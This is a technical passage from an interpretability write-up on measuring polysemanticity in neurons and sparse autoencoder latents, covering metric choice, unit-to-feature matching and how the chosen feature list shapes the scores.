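Scores computed from data change with how often features occur, as neuron A's F1 did when f2 became rare. Correlation with the matched feature ranks A as purer than B when features are present half the time, but ranks B as purer when they are present 5 percent of the time. Features that occur together can also inflate a score, as they did for MCC.

Scores computed from weights avoid this problem but can miss the effects of biases and activation functions, as capacity did when it ranked f2 highest.

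Dravid and colleagues note that judgments of monosemanticity in real models depend on the input distribution, the evaluation procedure and how finely one divides meanings. In a synthetic task, the experimenter can isolate the effect of the input distribution by keeping the network fixed, making all features independent and equally frequent, and computing the score again. The new inputs may be unlike those the network was trained on, so both scores are worth reporting.

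### Matching units to features

One-to-one matching penalizes duplicate latents even if they are pure. Free matching pairs each latent with its closest feature, so the polysemanticity score doesn't penalize duplicates, but it also doesn't account for missing features.

Free matching can also pick the best unit for each feature, so one mixed unit may be matched to several features. A metric's name does not always show which matching it uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute MCC with a one-to-one matching, as do Joshi and colleagues. *From Isolation to Entanglement* describes its MCC as the average of each concept's highest correlation with any latent, so two concepts can share a latent. In the example network, with features present half the time, switching from one-to-one matching to this version would raise the MCC from 0.64 to 0.66 and count neuron A for both f1 and f2.

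### Single features or combinations

Testing one feature at a time makes the conjunction neuron ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1.5) look unused and the mixed neuron ReLU(f1 + 0.6·f2 + 0.6·f3 − 0.8) look pure. Sampling derivatives where the neurons are active gives feature counts of 2 and 2.2, respectively.

Natural data contain combinations of features only in their usual proportions, so rare combinations may be missing, and features that usually occur together are hard to tell apart. In a synthetic task, one can sample features independently and make rare combinations common. This works only for features that can vary separately, so it does not work for a circle and the pixels that form it.

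### Does the network use the listed features?

All these metrics assume that the experimenter has listed the features the network should represent. Mencattini and colleagues point out that an SAE's polysemanticity depends on the reference concepts as well as on the SAE. The same is true of an ordinary neuron.

Suppose every feature is either present or absent, and we replace f1 and f2 on the list with one feature, g, meaning "f1 or f2". Neuron A now fires exactly when g is present. Its activation ratio rises from 1/2 to 1 and its F1 score becomes 1, so A now counts as monosemantic even though the network has not changed.

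With the shorter list, g and f3 are not enough to predict B. When both are present, B fires if g is present because of f1 alone and is silent if f2 is present, yet the list describes both inputs in the same way. The list also violates Plettscher's requirement that every possible example have a unique combination of coefficients.

One could instead keep f1 and f2 and add g to the list. A score based only on the best match, such as the F1 score, would still be perfect for A. A score that includes every listed feature related to A would get worse, because there are now three. With f1, f2 and f3 each present half the time, applying DCI's formula to mutual information raises A's effective number of features from 2 to 2.9 and lowers its disentanglement from 0.37 to 0.23.

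If any logical combination of features could itself count as a feature, every neuron would be monosemantic. Three on/off features have eight possible patterns, which allow 2⁸ = 256 different on/off properties. For any neuron that depends only on these features, one of the 256 describes exactly when it fires. The usual definition of polysemanticity avoids this by requiring the features to be "unrelated", but the metrics' formulas do not test whether they are.

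The list also sets the scale of each feature. If f2 is recorded as a percentage from 0 to 100 instead of a number from 0 to 1, A's derivative with respect to it becomes 0.01, and A's gradient count drops from 2 to 1.01. Rescaling a column this way also changes capacity, but it doesn't change mutual information or cosines with the true directions.

#### When the task settles the list

A well-designed task can remove much of this freedom. Jermyn and colleagues chose tasks in which the features would be "naturally useful". In their main task, the network had to output each of the 512 features separately, so confusing two features increased the loss. If the network must output f1 and f2 separately, g cannot replace them, and neuron A merges two features that the network must distinguish. If the network only has to detect whether f1 or f2 is present, A computes exactly what is needed, and there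 is little reason to call it mixed.

Knowing which features generated the data does not settle which features a metric should measure neurons against. In Plettscher's simplest experiment, the target was two numbers, each a linear combination of 32 features. All the networks were linear, so two neurons per hidden layer, each mixing most of the features, were enough for the best possible prediction. The task did not reward keeping the 32 features separate. The neurons were still polysemantic by the measurement, but this does not show that they failed to separate features the task required them to separate.

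Plettscher's test of relevance does not solve this problem, because any feature with some power to predict the correct output passes it. If the correct output is g, then f1, f2 and g all pass.

#### When the network uses something else

Even when every listed feature is useful, a network may compute the answer in another way. Jermyn and colleagues tried several ways of analyzing their most polysemantic networks, including presenting several features at once, but could not work out the algorithm. The features were useful for the task, since they were its correct output, but they may not have been the best units for describing the hidden layer.

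Sometimes several lists of features are equally correct. Joshi and colleagues describe an electric circuit with a resistor, in which temperature determines resistance, and voltage equals current times resistance. All four quantities can be measured, but only two of them can vary freely. A neuron that tracks voltage is pure if the list contains all four quantities, but it is a mixture if the list contains only temperature and current, which also describe the circuit completely. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the later task and cannot be determined from the representation.

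Language has a similar ambiguity, because a latent that fires for both senses of "bank" is pure if the listed features are words but mixed if they are meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that 18 to 32 percent of the active latents per layer in SAEs for GPT-2 did not distinguish between different senses of a word. Using four times as many latents barely changed this. One latent in the study responded to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", so it was mixed whether the features are words or meanings.

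A network may also represent the listed features along directions that do not line up with its neurons, as in the rotated pair. The list is then correct, and a rotation would reveal the features. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) argues that a theory of interpretability should not assume that features are linear directions. It allows other reversible transformations of a layer and treats rotations as a special case, which is enough if features are linear directions.

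*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean four different things: neurons, directions, SAE latents and parts of circuits. All four are inside the model, whereas the features on an experimenter's list are properties of the data. A network can represent a listed property well even if no single part of the network corresponds to it.

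*Causal Abstraction* treats any proposed division into features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute, and it makes sense to treat a feature list the same way. The list containing g and f3 fails such a test because B behaves differently on inputs that the list describes as identical.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* includes a partial check of this kind. It splits sentiment into positive, neutral and negative before computing MCC, because a concept with several values might not lie along one direction. Linear probes detected each value accurately and performed at chance on the other concepts. This showed that the model's activations encoded these values linearly, but not that the model used them.

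SynthSAEBench makes every feature a direction, so an SAE's success on it would not show that the features of real models are directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test because an SAE design that fails under these favorable conditions has little chance of working on a real language model.

### Choosing a metric

Each of these scores needs a baseline from random units. Joshi and colleagues also advise using several metrics when there are more units than features. The following pairs of metrics suit different questions.

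- **What does it mean when this neuron fires?** Report precision and recall for the best-matching feature, along with how often the neuron fires when each other feature is present without it.
- **What can change this neuron's activation?** Report the gradient count from sampled derivatives and the reciprocal of the activation ratio. A difference between them can reveal inhibition, as in neuron B (2 versus 1), or features that act only in combination. If there are many weak ties, add the exponential of the entropy, which is more sensitive to their number.
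- **How much do features overlap in this layer?** Report capacity. If the neurons have their own activation functions, add the polysemanticity score, because capacity cannot detect rotation.
- **Has an SAE learned the true directions?** Report the polysemanticity score and the average nearest-match cosine, which would expose missing features. Then use F1 to check that the latents fire at the right times.
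- **Does the layer contain every feature, each in its own units?** Report R² for each feature and DCI disentanglement. R² cannot detect mixing. Disentanglement can miss absent features: Joshi and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 with enough data if a layer keeps some independent features in separate units and drops the rest. One of their experiments shows it declining instead, which is another reason not to rely on it for coverage.
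- **Does the network use this unit for only one feature?** Remove or steer the unit and measure the effect on every known feature. Report precision as well, because a unit can have a very specific effect on the output and still fire for several features.
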